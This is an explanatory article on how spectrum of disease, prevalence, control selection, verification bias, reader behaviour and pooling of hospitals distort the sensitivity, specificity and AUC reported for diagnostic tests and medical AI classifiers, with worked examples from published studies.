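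Specificity also depends on which people without the disease are in the test set. Suppose the classifier correctly labels as negative 97% of healthy volunteers but only 75% of patients with conditions that resemble the disease. If the disease-free cases are 90% volunteers and 10% such patients, its specificity is 94.8%. With equal numbers of each, it is 86%.

The class ratio does not affect these calculations. Two test sets could each have 500 diseased and 500 non-diseased cases, yet one could give a sensitivity of 0.88 and a specificity of 0.948, and the other 0.705 and 0.86. A positive result multiplies the odds of disease by 17 with the first pair of figures and by 5 with the second, so at a prevalence of 1% the PPV is 15% with the first pair and 5% with the second.

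Heart attacks are a real example with very similar numbers. Some cause a characteristic rise in one part of the electrocardiogram (ECG) trace, the ST segment, while others show only subtle signs or none. *Artificial intelligence–based ECG as a triage tool for acute myocardial infarction* (Gaelzer, Batista and colleagues, 2026) combined ten studies of AI programs that read ECGs, with 94,510 participants. Pooled sensitivity was 94.4% for heart attacks with the ST rise and 65.0% for those without it. A program with these sensitivities would have an overall sensitivity of 89% on a test set where 80% of the heart attacks had the ST rise, and 74% on one where 30% did.

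In the same meta-analysis, pooled sensitivity was 92.3% in retrospective studies and 66.2% in prospective ones. The prospective studies may have contained more heart attacks without the ST rise, for which sensitivity was close to 66.2%, so the retrospective design may not explain the whole gap.

### A continuous trait cut at a threshold

Dividing patients into early and advanced is a simplification, because many diseases have no natural boundary. Doctors diagnose diabetes when fasting glucose reaches 7.0 mmol/L, but a person at 6.9 is hardly different from a person at 7.1. Brenner and Gefeller (1997) built a model of this situation. Each person has a true value X of some trait, and has the disease if X is at or above a cut-off c. The test measures X with some error, giving a value Z, and is positive if Z is at or above c. Then

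Sensitivity = P(Z ≥ c, given X ≥ c)

Specificity = P(Z < c, given X < c)

A small error changes how a case is classified only if the case is near c, the cutoff for disease. Sensitivity therefore depends on the share of diseased cases that are just above c, and specificity on the share of non-diseased cases that are just below it.

For example, suppose X is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and the measurement error is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5. Shifting the whole population relative to the cut-off changes the prevalence but not the test.

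| Prevalence | Sensitivity | Specificity | Factor by which a positive result multiplies the odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.3% | 0.73 | 0.98 | 35 |
| 10% | 0.77 | 0.95 | 14 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.85 | 5.8 |

When a disease is rare, most people who have it are barely over the cutoff that defines it, so the test misses many of them. Most people without the disease are far below the cutoff and easy to rule out. When half the population has the disease, more of the people with it are well above the cutoff and more of those without it are just below, so sensitivity is higher and specificity is lower.

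A team that measured this test's sensitivity and specificity in the population with 50% prevalence and put them into the PPV formula would predict a PPV of 12% at a prevalence of 2.3%. The true PPV in the model is 45%, so the high-prevalence study makes the test look worse than it would be in screening.

In similar simulations by Usher-Smith and colleagues, sensitivity and specificity each varied by about 30 percentage points, and the factor in the last column changed tenfold. They also simulated a population with two humps, one mostly healthy and one mostly diseased, with few people in between. At a prevalence of 20%, the test had a sensitivity of 98% and a specificity of 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the single-hump population. A study can artificially create this gap between the humps by taking its cases from a hospital and its controls from the community.

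### What happens in real studies

In *The association of sensitivity and specificity with disease prevalence*, Murad, Lin and colleagues (2023) checked the predicted pattern in 6,909 studies of diagnostic tests from 552 meta-analyses in Cochrane reviews. Within each meta-analysis, they sorted the studies into quarters by prevalence and compared the sensitivity and specificity of each higher quarter with those of the lowest. They adjusted for test type, medical field, setting and risk of bias.

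Sensitivity rose and specificity fell as prevalence increased. Compared with the lowest quarter of prevalence, the odds ratios for the second, third and highest quarters were 1.17, 1.32 and 1.47 for sensitivity, and 0.74, 0.65 and 0.47 for specificity.

How much an odds ratio changes sensitivity or specificity depends on the starting value. A sensitivity of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 that the test detects a diseased person. Multiplying by an odds ratio of 1.47 gives 5.88 to 1, or a sensitivity of 85%. A specificity of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, and multiplying by 0.47 gives 8.93 to 1, or 90%.

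| | Lowest quarter by prevalence | Highest quarter by prevalence |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 60% | 69% |
| | 80% | 85% |
| | 90% | 93% |
| Specificity | 80% | 65% |
| | 90% | 81% |
| | 95% | 90% |

The fall in specificity from 95% to 90% doubles the false alarms. Murad and colleagues found larger differences when they grouped studies by fixed bands of prevalence instead of quarters. In studies where more than 75% of patients had the disease, compared with those where at most 25% did, the odds ratios were 1.98 for sensitivity and 0.28 for specificity. These would raise sensitivity from 80% to 89% and lower specificity from 95% to 84%.

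An earlier analysis of 23 meta-analyses, which both Murad and colleagues and Usher-Smith and colleagues cite, found a significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity in about a third of them. Specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point rise in prevalence, while sensitivity showed no consistent trend. In some meta-analyses there was hardly any effect, but in others sensitivity or specificity differed by as much as 40 points between the studies with the lowest and highest prevalence. In CT scans for blood clots in the lung, estimated specificity was 97% where a quarter of the patients had a clot and 58% where four-fifths did.

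Both analyses left out case-control studies, in which researchers recruit diseased and non-diseased people separately and so choose the prevalence. Murad and colleagues excluded 571 studies for this reason. The odds ratios therefore describe differences between groups of patients whom doctors actually tested, and do not predict what happens when a developer adds cases to a test set. If the developer draws extra cases at random from the same population, sensitivity and specificity should not change. If the developer instead takes all the patients of a specialist clinic, where cases are common, specificity may be lower than in screening. Adding cases makes a classifier look better in some studies and worse in others, depending on where the extra cases and their comparison group come from.

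### Why prevalence and accuracy move together

Sensitivity and specificity are not defined in terms of prevalence, so if they change with it, something else must be changing too. Referral is an obvious candidate. Suppose 1,000 people see their family doctor. Of these, 50 have early disease, 50 have advanced disease, 90 have a look-alike condition and 810 have neither. The doctor refers 25 of the early cases, 45 of the advanced cases, 54 of the people with look-alikes and 81 of the rest. The detection rates from the first example give the following figures before and after referral.

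| | All 1,000 patients | The 205 referred patients |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | 10% | 34% |
| Sensitivity | 0.775 | 0.825 |
| Specificity | 0.948 | 0.882 |

The doctor has removed the easy negatives and many of the difficult positives. This alone produces both trends in Murad and colleagues' data.

Errors in the reference standard, the method that researchers use to decide who has the disease, can produce the same trends without any change in the patients. Suppose a classifier has a true sensitivity of 0.80 and a true specificity of 0.95, and the reference standard wrongly labels 2% of healthy people as diseased. At a prevalence of 2%, about half of the people with the "diseased" label are healthy. The classifier correctly clears most of them, but the researchers count this as missing disease, and its measured sensitivity is 0.43. At a prevalence of 50%, few of the labels are wrong, and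 measured sensitivity is 0.79. Now suppose that the reference standard instead misses 10% of the diseased. Those missed cases sit among the "healthy" and count as false positives when the classifier flags them. They are too few to matter at a prevalence of 2%, where measured specificity is 0.95, but at 50% it drops to 0.88. (These figures assume that the classifier and the reference standard make their mistakes independently.)

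A third explanation is that doctors choose stricter tests or thresholds where disease is rare, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity even if patients were equally hard to diagnose in every setting. *Why sensitivity and specificity were ‘associated with’ prevalence*, a published reply to Murad and colleagues, argues that readers should have expected this pattern. It notes that a low-prevalence setting requires very high specificity, and that the 6,909 results come from different tests for different conditions, with no logical link between them.

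The first part of this objection is weaker than the second, because Murad and colleagues compared studies within a meta-analysis, where the reviewers had judged them similar enough to combine. But thresholds can differ within a meta-analysis too, and the size of the effect fits this explanation quite well. If a test goes from 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity to 85% and 90%, its balanced accuracy stays the same. Sensitivity rises and specificity falls, as they would if someone lowered the threshold.

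Murad and colleagues could not separate these causes with their data. They could not examine the threshold or errors in the reference standard, among other factors, and only 14 of their 92 reviews discussed spectrum. They suggest using prevalence as a stand-in for spectrum. If prevalence in a study is very different from prevalence in a reader's own clinic, the reader should doubt that the study's sensitivity and specificity apply there. The third explanation does not apply to an AI classifier with a fixed threshold, but the first two remain possible.

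### Clear cases against healthy controls

Inflated accuracy is most likely in the case-control studies missing from these analyses, especially those that compare definite cases with healthy people and exclude everyone in between.

Lijmer, Mol and colleagues (1999), in *Empirical evidence of design-related bias in studies of diagnostic tests*, measured the effect by comparing studies of the same test that had different designs. They covered 218 evaluations and used the diagnostic odds ratio, which combines both measures:

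[Se / (1 − Se)] × [Sp / (1 − Sp)]

Studies with a separate control group had diagnostic odds ratios 3.0 times as high as those of studies that used a clinical population (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 4.5). A classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 has a diagnostic odds ratio of (0.80/0.20) × (0.95/0.05) = 76. If that ratio tripled and specificity stayed at 0.95, the reported sensitivity would rise from 0.80 to 0.92.

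A later analysis of 487 studies estimated the ratio at 4.9 for studies that compared severe cases with healthy people, but only five studies had this design, and the confidence interval ran from 0.6 to 37. The inflation was severe for a bacterial infection test and much smaller for an alcohol questionnaire, so no single correction factor will work for every test.

In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Akhtar, Tanveer and Arshad (2026) isolated the effect of the control group on AI classifiers. They tested how well four models recognized tuberculosis on chest X-rays by comparing each image with a written description. Three of the models were trained on medical images and one, OpenCLIP, on general images. Each model was tested on the same 200 tuberculosis images twice, first with 800 images of healthy people as controls and then with 800 images of people with other illnesses. Prevalence was 20% both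 times, so only the type of control changed.

| Model | AUC against healthy controls | AUC against sick controls | AUC against both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedSigLIP | 0.953 | 0.647 | 0.800 |
| BioMedCLIP | 0.872 | 0.611 | 0.742 |
| CheXficient | 0.865 | 0.725 | 0.795 |
| OpenCLIP | 0.602 | 0.527 | 0.564 |

The last column is the average of the two before it, apart from rounding. Each pair in the AUC contains one non-diseased case, so if a share h of those cases is healthy,

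AUC = h × AUC against healthy + (1 − h) × AUC against sick.

Which model scores higher depends on how many of the controls are healthy. With 90% healthy controls, the formula gives MedSigLIP 0.92 and CheXficient 0.85. With 10%, it gives MedSigLIP 0.68 and CheXficient 0.74. The scores are equal when about 47% of the controls are healthy. The models' overall scores on this data set are almost equal because about half of its controls are healthy. A hospital choosing between the models would need to know what its patients without tuberculosis usually have.

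On a second data set, from two Vietnamese hospitals, the three medical models had AUCs between 0.78 and 0.95 when the controls had no abnormal findings. When the controls were patients with pneumonia or a lung tumour, all the AUCs fell below 0.5, so the models usually gave these patients higher tuberculosis scores than patients with tuberculosis. The models seem to respond more to whether a lung is abnormal than to which disease is present. The labels come from radiologists' readings of the X-rays, not laboratory tests for the bacterium, so some may be wrong, but label errors could hardly explain MedSigLIP's drop from 0.918 to 0.331.

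*Artificial Intelligence for Tuberculosis Screening and Detection* (2026) warns that vendors' own data sets may have too many cases of obvious disease and too many images taken under ideal conditions.

The effect depends on the test. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* (2026) reviewed a test that detects the genetic material of the tuberculosis bacterium. Some of the studies had enrolled controls who were not suspected of having the disease. Without those studies, pooled sensitivity was 0.80 and specificity was 0.99, and the overall result changed little. Other spinal diseases are not caused by the bacterium, so they are unlikely to produce a false positive. An image classifier lacks this protection because different diseases can look similar in an image.

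A narrow control group can also be hard to distinguish from the cases. *Deep learning in the early diagnosis of acute aortic dissection* (Eggleton, Ryan and Gallego, 2026) reviewed AI for detecting a tear in the wall of the aorta, which causes about 1 in 980 emergency department visits for chest pain without injury. One study of 277 patients compared these tears only with heart attacks, in nearly equal numbers, and reported an AUC of 0.968 using ECGs and laboratory results. With ECGs alone, its AUC was 0.855. Two much larger studies of patients with chest pain, which also used ECGs alone, reported AUCs of 0.863 and 0.936. A heart attack is one of the hardest conditions to tell from an aortic tear, so the choice of controls may not have inflated the small study's AUC. However, the study does not show how well the model would handle the many other causes of chest pain.

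### Leaving out unreadable and doubtful cases

Researchers can narrow the spectrum after collecting their patients, by dropping blurred images or cases on which the experts disagreed. In the balanced test set of 500 diseased and 500 non-diseased cases, if 60 of the diseased cases are doubtful and the classifier detects 24 of them, dropping all 60 raises sensitivity from 0.80 to 376 / 440 = 0.85. If 50 of the non-diseased cases are doubtful and it correctly rules out disease in 35 of them, dropping all 50 raises specificity from 0.95 to 440 / 450 = 0.98. Together, these exclusions remove 11% of the cases and lower the false-positive rate from 5% to 2.2%.

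If a paper gives the number of cases excluded from each class, readers can at least calculate lower and upper limits for sensitivity and specificity with those cases included. In this example, the classifier found 376 of the 440 diseased cases that remained after 60 were excluded. Its sensitivity would have been 0.75 if it had missed all 60 and 0.87 if it had found them all.

Gaelzer and colleagues judged five of the ten ECG studies they reviewed to have a high risk of bias. The main problem with patient selection was inappropriate exclusions, which they expect made the programs look more accurate, though they did not measure by how much. The later analysis of 487 studies gives a rough idea of the size of the effect for tests in general. Studies that did not enrol patients consecutively had diagnostic odds ratios about 1.5 times as high as those that did. This is an average, and some exclusions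 have the opposite effect. Leaving out the most obvious cases, perhaps to spare those patients an invasive reference test, makes a classifier look worse.

Excluding cases is harmful only if the missing cases are harder or easier than the rest. *Retrospective validation of an artificial intelligence system for diagnostic assessment* (2025), a plan for testing an AI system on old prostate biopsies, explains that some slides are missing because hospitals discard them after a set period, such as ten years. A slide's age has little to do with how difficult it is to read. The plan also states that few slides were too poor to use and that these did not come from particular groups of patients or tumours. In the plan, patient selection is a greater concern, because half of the patients died of their cancer, far more than in ordinary practice, and one of the two groups consists mostly of lower-grade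 tumours.

### Checking only some of the results

Estimates of sensitivity and specificity are also biased when the classifier's result influences who gets the reference test. This happens easily because doctors investigate people with positive results and send the others home.

Suppose a classifier with a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.95 is used to test 10,000 people, of whom 1,000 have the disease. Doctors verify every positive result but only one in ten negative results, chosen at random.

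| | Everyone | Verified people only |
|---|---|---|
| True positives | 800 | 800 |
| False negatives | 200 | 20 |
| False positives | 450 | 450 |
| True negatives | 8,550 | 855 |
| Sensitivity | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| Specificity | 0.95 | 0.66 |

When doctors verify every positive result from the classifier but only one in ten negative results, the test set leaves out most of the missed cases and most of the true negatives. Sensitivity then looks nearly perfect and specificity looks poor, while PPV is unaffected. Researchers can correct the estimates by counting each verified negative result ten times, as with the sampling weights for an enriched test set, provided that the doctors chose which negatives to verify at random. If they chose patients who still seemed ill, the weights will be wrong.

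An exchange about a rapid COVID-19 test shows the two errors on a smaller scale. The published study reported a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 89.1%, but 1,525 patients had not had the laboratory test used as the reference standard. In *Response to the letter by Prof Jonathan Deeks* (2021), the researchers asked the 20 family doctors involved how many of these patients should have been in the study. Fifteen replied, with estimates between 1% and 10%. Adding 10% of these patients to the negative results lowered sensitivity to 92.4% and raised specificity to 93.3%. The researchers considered the change marginal. Both figures moved in the expected direction, but the size of the change depends on the doctors' memories.

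Researchers often verify negatives by a weaker method than positives, such as following up women with normal mammograms instead of taking a biopsy. A cancer the classifier missed then counts as a miss only if it is found during the follow-up, so a short follow-up makes sensitivity look higher. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, give this as the reason measured sensitivity is lower in Sweden, which counts cancers for two years after screening, than under a standard that counts them for one. Lijmer and colleagues found that studies with different reference tests for positive and negative results had diagnostic odds ratios 2.2 times as high as studies with a single reference test.

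One AI study of ECGs, covering 35,981 people in Taiwan, did not use angiography, an X-ray examination of the heart's arteries, to confirm every ST-elevation heart attack. Gaelzer and colleagues marked the study down because some of its labels could be wrong. If a diagnosis rests partly on the ECG, a program that reads the ECG will agree with that diagnosis too often.

### How readers behave when disease is rare

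A classifier with a fixed threshold gives an image the same result regardless of the other images in the test set, but a person's reading of that image can change with the mix of cases. A radiologist who screens healthy women sees very few cancers, while one who takes part in an enriched study may see cancer in half the cases. This matters for AI because many products assist a human reader, and developers often test the reader and product together on enriched sets.

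Al-Bazzaz and colleagues took 758 mammograms from a Swedish screening programme, half of them from women who received a cancer diagnosis within two years. They had the original radiologists' decisions from routine screening. Three other radiologists, who were not told how many of the images showed cancer, read them without AI and then, at least six weeks later, with it. As in the screening programme, two radiologists read each mammogram and discussed any that either had flagged.

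| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Original screening | 61% | 98% |
| Enriched study, without AI | 81% | 67% |
| Enriched study, with AI | 75% | 86% |

In the enriched study, the radiologists found many more of the cancers but also wanted to recall a third of the healthy women, too many for any screening programme. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think that the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously began to flag images on weaker evidence. It may also have mattered that the original radiologists were different people and could see each woman's earlier mammograms and any symptoms she had reported. Earlier mammograms help radiologists recognize harmless features that have been there for years, so not having them could explain part of the fall in specificity.

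A test set in which half of the images show cancer does not always have such a strong effect. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists* (2025), a study from Singapore, junior radiologists reading without AI had a sensitivity of 56.9%, a specificity of 94.6% and an accuracy of 75.8%. The accuracy is halfway between the sensitivity and the specificity, so about half of the cases must have been cancers. Yet these readers were almost as reluctant to flag healthy women as the Swedish radiologists were in routine screening.

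The shift in the Swedish study makes it hard to say what the AI would do in practice. In the enriched study, the AI raised the readers' specificity by 19 points and lowered their sensitivity by 6. With its help, they found 16 cancers that they had missed before but missed 39 that they had found. But an earlier study had set the AI's threshold to match the specificity of an average radiologist in ordinary screening, while the enriched study's readers had been using an unusually low threshold, which the AI raised. On the same images, before any discussion, the original radiologists had flagged 64% of the cancers and 4% of the healthy women, and the AI alone flagged 69% and 4%. Radiologists who already flag so few healthy women have no excess of false alarms for the AI to remove, and following it might raise their sensitivity instead of lowering it.

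Researchers cannot remove this problem by reweighting the results to a realistic prevalence. Reweighting corrects the proportion of cancers, but the readers still made their decisions while seeing cancer unusually often. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (2026) acknowledges that enrichment may have made its readers more vigilant, and recommends interpreting their error-correction rates as relative effects, not as forecasts for a screening programme. It argues that comparisons between its study arms remain valid because both arms were equally enriched and every reader worked in both. This reasoning supports comparisons within the study, but it is less convincing as a basis for predicting AI's effect in a screening programme, since the Swedish results suggest that the effect depends on how readily the reader was already flagging cases.

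Asking readers to rate their suspicion on a scale helps somewhat, because researchers can then compute an AUC, which does not depend on each reader's threshold for recall. But researchers have to observe readers in ordinary screening to learn how many cancers they will find with AI and how many healthy women they will recall.

AI can also change the prevalence of cancer that radiologists face in daily work. Some programmes may use it to sort mammograms into high-risk and low-risk lists before anyone reads them. Many studies of such sorting have estimated its benefits by reusing the decisions radiologists made on unsorted images. But Al-Bazzaz and colleagues expect radiologists to flag more cases on the high-risk list and fewer on the low-risk list, where they could miss cancers they would have caught had the images not been sorted.

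## How pooling hospitals with different disease rates raises the AUC

Merging cases from several hospitals can change the AUC a great deal, although adding more cases of the same kind to one class does not. Suppose hospitals A and B each contribute 1,000 patients to a test set, of whom 400 at A and 100 at B have the disease. A useless classifier scores every patient from A higher than every patient from B, perhaps because A's scanner produces darker images, and orders the patients within each hospital at random. Its AUC is 0.5 at each hospital but 0.70 on the pooled test set.

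### Same-site and cross-site pairs

Each pair that the AUC compares has one diseased and one non-diseased patient. In a pooled test set, the two patients may come from the same hospital or from different ones. The example has 500 × 1,500 = 750,000 pairs.

| Diseased patient from | Non-diseased patient from | Number of pairs | Share of all pairs | Share ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 400 × 600 = 240,000 | 32% | 0.5 |
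| B | B | 100 × 900 = 90,000 | 12% | 0.5 |
| A | B | 400 × 900 = 360,000 | 48% | 1 |
| B | A | 100 × 600 = 60,000 | 8% | 0 |

The pooled AUC is the average of the last column, weighted by the share of pairs:

0.32 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0.5 + 0.48 × 1 + 0.08 × 0 = 0.70.

The same calculation works for any number of hospitals. If w is the share of pairs whose two patients come from the same site, then

Pooled AUC = w × (AUC over same-site pairs) + (1 − w) × (AUC over cross-site pairs).

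The AUC over same-site pairs is the within-site AUC. Its weight w, the fraction of pairs in which both patients come from the same site, can be small. With ten hospitals of equal size and equal prevalence, w is only one tenth.

Pooling inflates the AUC in this way when the hospitals differ in prevalence and the classifier tends to give higher scores at the hospital with more disease. In the example, pairs with a diseased patient from A and a non-diseased patient from B are six times as common as the reverse, so a classifier that scores patients from A higher ranks far more cross-site pairs correctly than incorrectly, even if it has no information about the disease. If the classifier also had an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital, its pooled AUC would be 0.44 × 0.75 + 0.48 = 0.81.

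A classifier that used only the hospital's identity would call every patient from A positive and every patient from B negative. The AUC of a yes-or-no test like this is the average of its sensitivity and specificity. Here A supplies 80% of the diseased patients and B supplies 60% of the non-diseased, so the sensitivity is 0.80, the specificity is 0.60, and the AUC is (0.80 + 0.60) / 2 = 0.70.

### Pneumonia in three hospital systems

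*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) showed how large this effect can be, using 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems.

| | X-rays | Share labelled as pneumonia | Mean age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai Hospital, New York | 42,396 | 34.2% | 63 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) Clinical Center | 112,120 | 1.2% | 47 |
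| Indiana University network | 3,807 | 1.0% | 50 |

Most of the Mount Sinai images came from portable scanners, which staff use for inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, while all of Indiana's patients were outpatients. Mount Sinai also had a looser labelling rule than the other two sites, because a program labelled an image as pneumonia whenever the radiologist's report raised it as a possibility. Some of the difference in prevalence may therefore come from labelling, but this affects the AUC in the same way as a real difference in disease rates.

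The researchers trained one neural network on Mount Sinai images, one on NIH images and one on both. They tested each network on held-out patients from both hospitals and on all the Indiana images.

| Training data | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC at NIH | AUC on both, pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.717 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.695 | 0.750 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
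| Both | 0.805 | 0.733 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In every row, the pooled AUC is higher than the AUC at either hospital. The network trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on the pooled test set, but only 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH. The networks trained on a single hospital scored 0.802 at Mount Sinai and 0.750 at NIH, so training on both hardly changed performance within each hospital. If a developer published only the pooled AUC, combining the data would seem to have greatly improved the network.

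Zech and colleagues then calculated that a rule ignoring the X-ray and ranking each patient by the average disease prevalence at their hospital would have an AUC of 0.861.

The test counts give the same figure. The pooled test set had 8,388 images from Mount Sinai and 22,062 from NIH. The published accuracies imply that about 35.8% of the Mount Sinai test images had the pneumonia label, slightly more than in the hospital's full dataset.

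| | Pneumonia | No pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 3,003 | 5,385 |
| NIH | 265 | 21,797 |
| Total | 3,268 | 27,182 |

Mount Sinai supplied 91.9% of the pneumonia cases and NIH supplied 80.2% of the others. The average of these is 0.860. (With the overall prevalence of 34.2%, the result is 0.857.)

The counts also show why the joint network scored so well. Only 25% of the pairs were same-site, 18.2% from Mount Sinai and 6.5% from NIH. Writing C for its AUC over the cross-site pairs,

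0.182 × 0.805 + 0.065 × 0.733 + 0.753 × C = 0.931,

so C is about 0.98. Ranking by hospital alone also gets 98% of the cross-site pairs right. The network did better than the trivial rule only on same-site pairs, where its AUC averaged 0.79 and the rule can do no better than 0.5.

Zech and colleagues report that the joint network did significantly worse in Indiana, with an AUC of 0.815, than on its own pooled test set, where it reached 0.931. This comparison is misleading because the pooled figure was too high. The network's AUC in Indiana was slightly higher than at either of the hospitals that supplied its training data, so there is no sign that it ranked Indiana's patients less well. However, Indiana had only 39 pneumonia images, and the 95% confidence interval for its AUC runs from 0.745 to 0.885.

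### Adding unfamiliar hospitals can raise the figure

A classifier's AUC can rise when the test set adds hospitals it has never seen, even if it does worse at each of them. The network trained only on Mount Sinai images had an AUC of 0.802 there, 0.717 at NIH and 0.756 in Indiana. On the pooled images from all three, its AUC was 0.871, which is 0.07 higher than at Mount Sinai alone.

Same-site pairs made up about 22% of the pairs in this larger test set, and the network's AUC over the cross-site pairs works out to about 0.90. The network had no training images from NIH or Indiana, so it cannot have learned that pneumonia is rare there. It may have scored Mount Sinai's patients higher because many of them were seriously ill and their lungs looked abnormal. A bedridden inpatient with pneumonia is easier to tell from a healthy outpatient than from another inpatient without pneumonia. Or the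 network may have learned from Mount Sinai's images that some feature, such as the look of a portable scan, goes with pneumonia. A high cross-site AUC therefore does not prove that a classifier recognizes hospitals, but it is a poor guide to how well the classifier works within any one of them.

### How easily a network recognizes the hospital

Zech and colleagues trained another network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from. It was right for 22,050 of 22,062 NIH images, 8,386 of 8,388 Mount Sinai images and 737 of 771 Indiana images. One clue was the metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark the patient's left or right side, because its style varies between hospitals. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, on average 36 of them were each enough to identify the hospital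 with at least 95% certainty.

Pooling departments within one hospital can also raise the AUC, but the size of the increase depends much more on how strongly a scan's source predicts its label than on how easily a classifier can recognize that source. At Mount Sinai, a network identified whether portable scans came from the inpatient wards or the emergency department without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%), but the difference is small and over 90% of these scans came from the wards, so ranking patients by department alone would give an AUC of only about 0.51. Department therefore explains very little of the network's AUC of 0.80 there.

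### Changing the prevalence on purpose

Zech and colleagues tested this by building five artificial data sets, each with 10,000 patients from Mount Sinai, 10,000 from NIH, and an overall pneumonia prevalence of 5%. They varied only how the pneumonia cases were divided between the hospitals. They trained a network on each data set, then tested it on held-back patients from the same mixture and on the Indiana images. The third column below shows the AUC that a classifier would get by using only the hospital's identity, calculated from the prevalences.

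| Prevalence at Mount Sinai | Prevalence at NIH | AUC from hospital alone | Network's pooled AUC | Network's AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.76 | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.71 | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.71 | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.76 | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When the two hospitals had the same prevalence, the network did equally well on the pooled test set and in Indiana. As the difference in prevalence grew, its AUC rose on the pooled test set and fell in Indiana.

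The pair formula predicts the pooled figures fairly well. Suppose a network ranks everyone from the high-prevalence hospital above everyone from the other, and orders the patients within each hospital with an AUC of 0.739, the balanced network's score. Its pooled AUC would be 0.87 in the most uneven data sets and 0.83 in the two milder ones. The real networks scored 0.899 and 0.849 in the most uneven sets, and 0.860 and 0.807 in the milder ones. At both levels, the higher score came when Mount Sinai had most of the cases, possibly because most same-site pairs then came from Mount Sinai, where the networks in the main experiment also did best.

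The fall in AUC in Indiana suggests that uneven training data also produced worse classifiers, in addition to inflating the test results. Once a network has reduced its training errors by recognizing the hospital, learning the signs of pneumonia reduces them by less. All four networks trained on uneven data had a lower AUC in Indiana than the network trained on balanced data. But Indiana had only 39 cases, so the estimates are rough, and the interval for the lowest AUC (0.552 to 0.730) overlaps with the interval for the balanced network (0.645 to 0.819). The evidence that uneven data made the classifiers worse is therefore weaker than the evidence that it inflated the pooled figures.

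### When each class has its own source

In the extreme case, every diseased patient comes from one source and every non-diseased patient from another. No pair of diseased and non-diseased patients then comes from the same source, so a classifier that recognizes the source perfectly has an AUC of 1 even if it cannot detect the disease.

Many early AI systems for COVID-19 had test sets like this. Hospitals had few COVID-19 X-rays to share in early 2020, so developers took some from public collections and added older X-rays of other patients. *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate* (Roberts, Driggs and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 61 studies of AI for COVID-19 on chest images and judged that none of the models was of potential clinical use. Sixteen of the studies took their comparison patients from a collection of pneumonia X-rays of children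 aged one to five. A network trained on these X-rays and on X-rays of adults with COVID-19 could score well by telling children from adults.

Roberts and colleagues also cite an experiment in which researchers removed the lungs from the images. A network could still identify which collection an image came from, with an AUC between 0.921 and 0.9997.

The sources were often hard to trace because people merged public collections and released them under new names. Roberts and colleagues call these merged collections "Frankenstein" data sets. In one study, the researchers claimed to have tested their model on outside data without realizing that it included both of the collections used for training.

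DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, rebuilt a typical data set of this kind to see what a network would learn from it. The 408 COVID-19 X-rays came from journal figures and websites, and the images without COVID-19 came from the NIH collection. Their networks lost half of their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from the Valencia region of Spain.

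They then looked for the features the networks relied on. In one experiment, they swapped the left-right markers between an X-ray of a patient with COVID-19 and one of a patient without it. The predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the healthy patient and fell by a factor of nearly 300 for the sick one. Moving a patient's shoulders to the top of the frame, where they tended to be in the COVID-19 images, also raised the predicted odds. These experiments altered only a few images, but the results agree with maps of the image regions that most influenced the networks. Those maps often highlighted the markers and the edges of the picture.

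DeGrave and colleagues tested whether performance fell simply because the journal figures showed more obvious disease, which would be a spectrum effect. They counted a Spanish patient as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on the X-ray, and the gap in performance remained.

The researchers had expected the Spanish data to be safer for training because all the images came from one region. Networks trained on them also did well on held-back Spanish images but badly on the first data set, which included journal figures and NIH images. The positive Spanish X-rays came from one collection, covering several hospitals in 2020, and the negative ones came from another, covering a single hospital in earlier years. The shared region therefore did not ensure that positive and negative images came from the same hospital.

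Zhang, Griner and colleagues compared two ways of collecting data in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023). They trained one network on COVIDx, a public dataset, and another on X-rays from Henry Ford Health in Michigan, where patients with and without COVID-19 came from the same hospitals during the same months.

| Training data | AUC on held-back images | Wisconsin | Spain | US multi-hospital collection |
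|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A reader choosing by the first column would have picked by far the worse network.

Zhang and colleagues also developed a test that can reveal such a problem before anyone trains a diagnostic model. They took 46,894 normal X-rays, altered the sharpness of half of them, and trained a network to tell the two halves apart. They trained a second network the same way for contrast. Neither network had learned anything about COVID-19, yet on COVIDx they separated positive from negative images with AUCs of 0.84 and 0.81, so the two classes must have differed in image quality. On the Wisconsin, Spanish and US multi-hospital data, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56, close to chance. The Spanish and US sets each pool many hospitals, so pooling does not always create this problem. The test detects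 only differences in sharpness and contrast, so a data set could pass it and still have telltale markers or a difference in age.

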